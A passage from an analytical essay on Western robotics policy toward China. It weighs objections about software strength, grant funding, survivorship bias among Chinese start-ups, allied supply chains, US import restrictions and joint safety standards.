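One objection is that Western countries should invest in what they already do well. In 2024 ITIF estimated that software made up about 80% of a robot's value and judged that China lagged in software and in combining machines into complete systems. An American trade publication honoured 50 products for innovation in 2022, of which 35 came from the United States and three from China, though the publication may know American companies better. On this view, a government that subsidises motors is competing where China is strongest.

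This is a good argument against trying to recreate Shenzhen's manufacturing base in the United States, but a weaker one against the six practices, because data sites, contests and common robots all help people write better software. A model that controls a robotic hand has to be trained on a real hand, whoever makes it. ITIF's judgement is also quickly becoming outdated, because the best Chinese models available for download now match or beat American ones in several tests.

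Supporters of basic research have a stronger point about failure. Cheung would pay companies according to measures such as completed tasks, hours without a breakdown and safety. That suits a parcel-sorting robot, but it would be a very bad way to fund a new kind of artificial muscle, which may fail for ten years before it becomes useful. Governments should therefore keep grants for unusual ideas separate from contracts for working machines, and should not cut the grants to pay for the contracts.

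### The failed companies and the risk of waste

Another objection is that foreigners study China's successful companies. ITIF reports more than 3,400 robotics start-ups in China since 2017, but most Western accounts discuss the same dozen or so. Few mention OneStar Robotics, which disbanded in 2025 within months of its founding. Suppose 100 companies redesign their robots every week and five succeed. A visitor who sees only those five may credit the weekly redesigns, but if five of 100 slower companies also succeed, redesigning weekly did not improve the chance of success.

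Nobody seems to have compared the Chinese robotics companies that survived with those that failed, so claims about why Unitree or UBTech succeeded deserve considerable doubt. The problem is smaller for research practices whose effects people can measure directly. For example, two-day delivery shortens the wait for a part even if the company later goes bankrupt, and Xiaomi's results on training data didn't depend on which robot makers survived.

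Critics of industrial policy would add that officials tend to choose the wrong projects and then keep funding them. The studies of Chinese subsidies support this criticism, particularly for subsidies that draw new companies into a crowded industry. This evidence favors funding facilities that many groups can use over supporting another humanoid maker in every region. A data site can waste money too, but funders can limit the loss by setting a test in advance. If a year of new recordings doesn't improve robots' scores on the fixed contest tasks, funders should change what the site records or close it.

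### Allied suppliers and cooperation with China

Buying from allies would usually be cheaper than copying China's whole supply chain. Casado and Neuberger argue that the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea could together make almost everything a robot needs. The Wire China also names Taiwan, which is developing parts for autonomous machines without Chinese suppliers. American labs therefore have no reason to wait for domestic versions of Japanese reducers or German screws.

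Supply from allied countries would reduce dependence on China but not end it. Casado and Neuberger note that even Sony's Japanese image sensors rely on rare earths refined in China and on Chinese lenses. Japanese and German motors also depend on China because of their magnets.

American policy is another obstacle. The rule against new foreign mobile robots makes no exception for allies. The White House's October import order, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), covers components as well as complete machines, and Stan reports that tariffs could follow after 180 days. Washington can't easily ask its allies to build a common supply chain while it restricts or taxes their exports. Exempting allied countries' research robots and parts would be a quick way to help American labs.

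SCSP also wants allied governments to block Chinese robot companies, because the American market alone is too small to support rivals. That might help Western manufacturers in the long run, but European labs would immediately lose access to the newest Unitree robots.

Western researchers can cooperate with China in areas that reveal little of military value. Burnstein told reporters in Beijing that countries should work together on safety standards for humanoids, and estimated that 40 to 50 Chinese companies already belong to A3, according to Zhang. A standard for how quickly a robot must stop near a person would be useful in both the United States and China. Researchers could also hold joint contests by attempting the same tasks in their own countries and publishing the full recordings.
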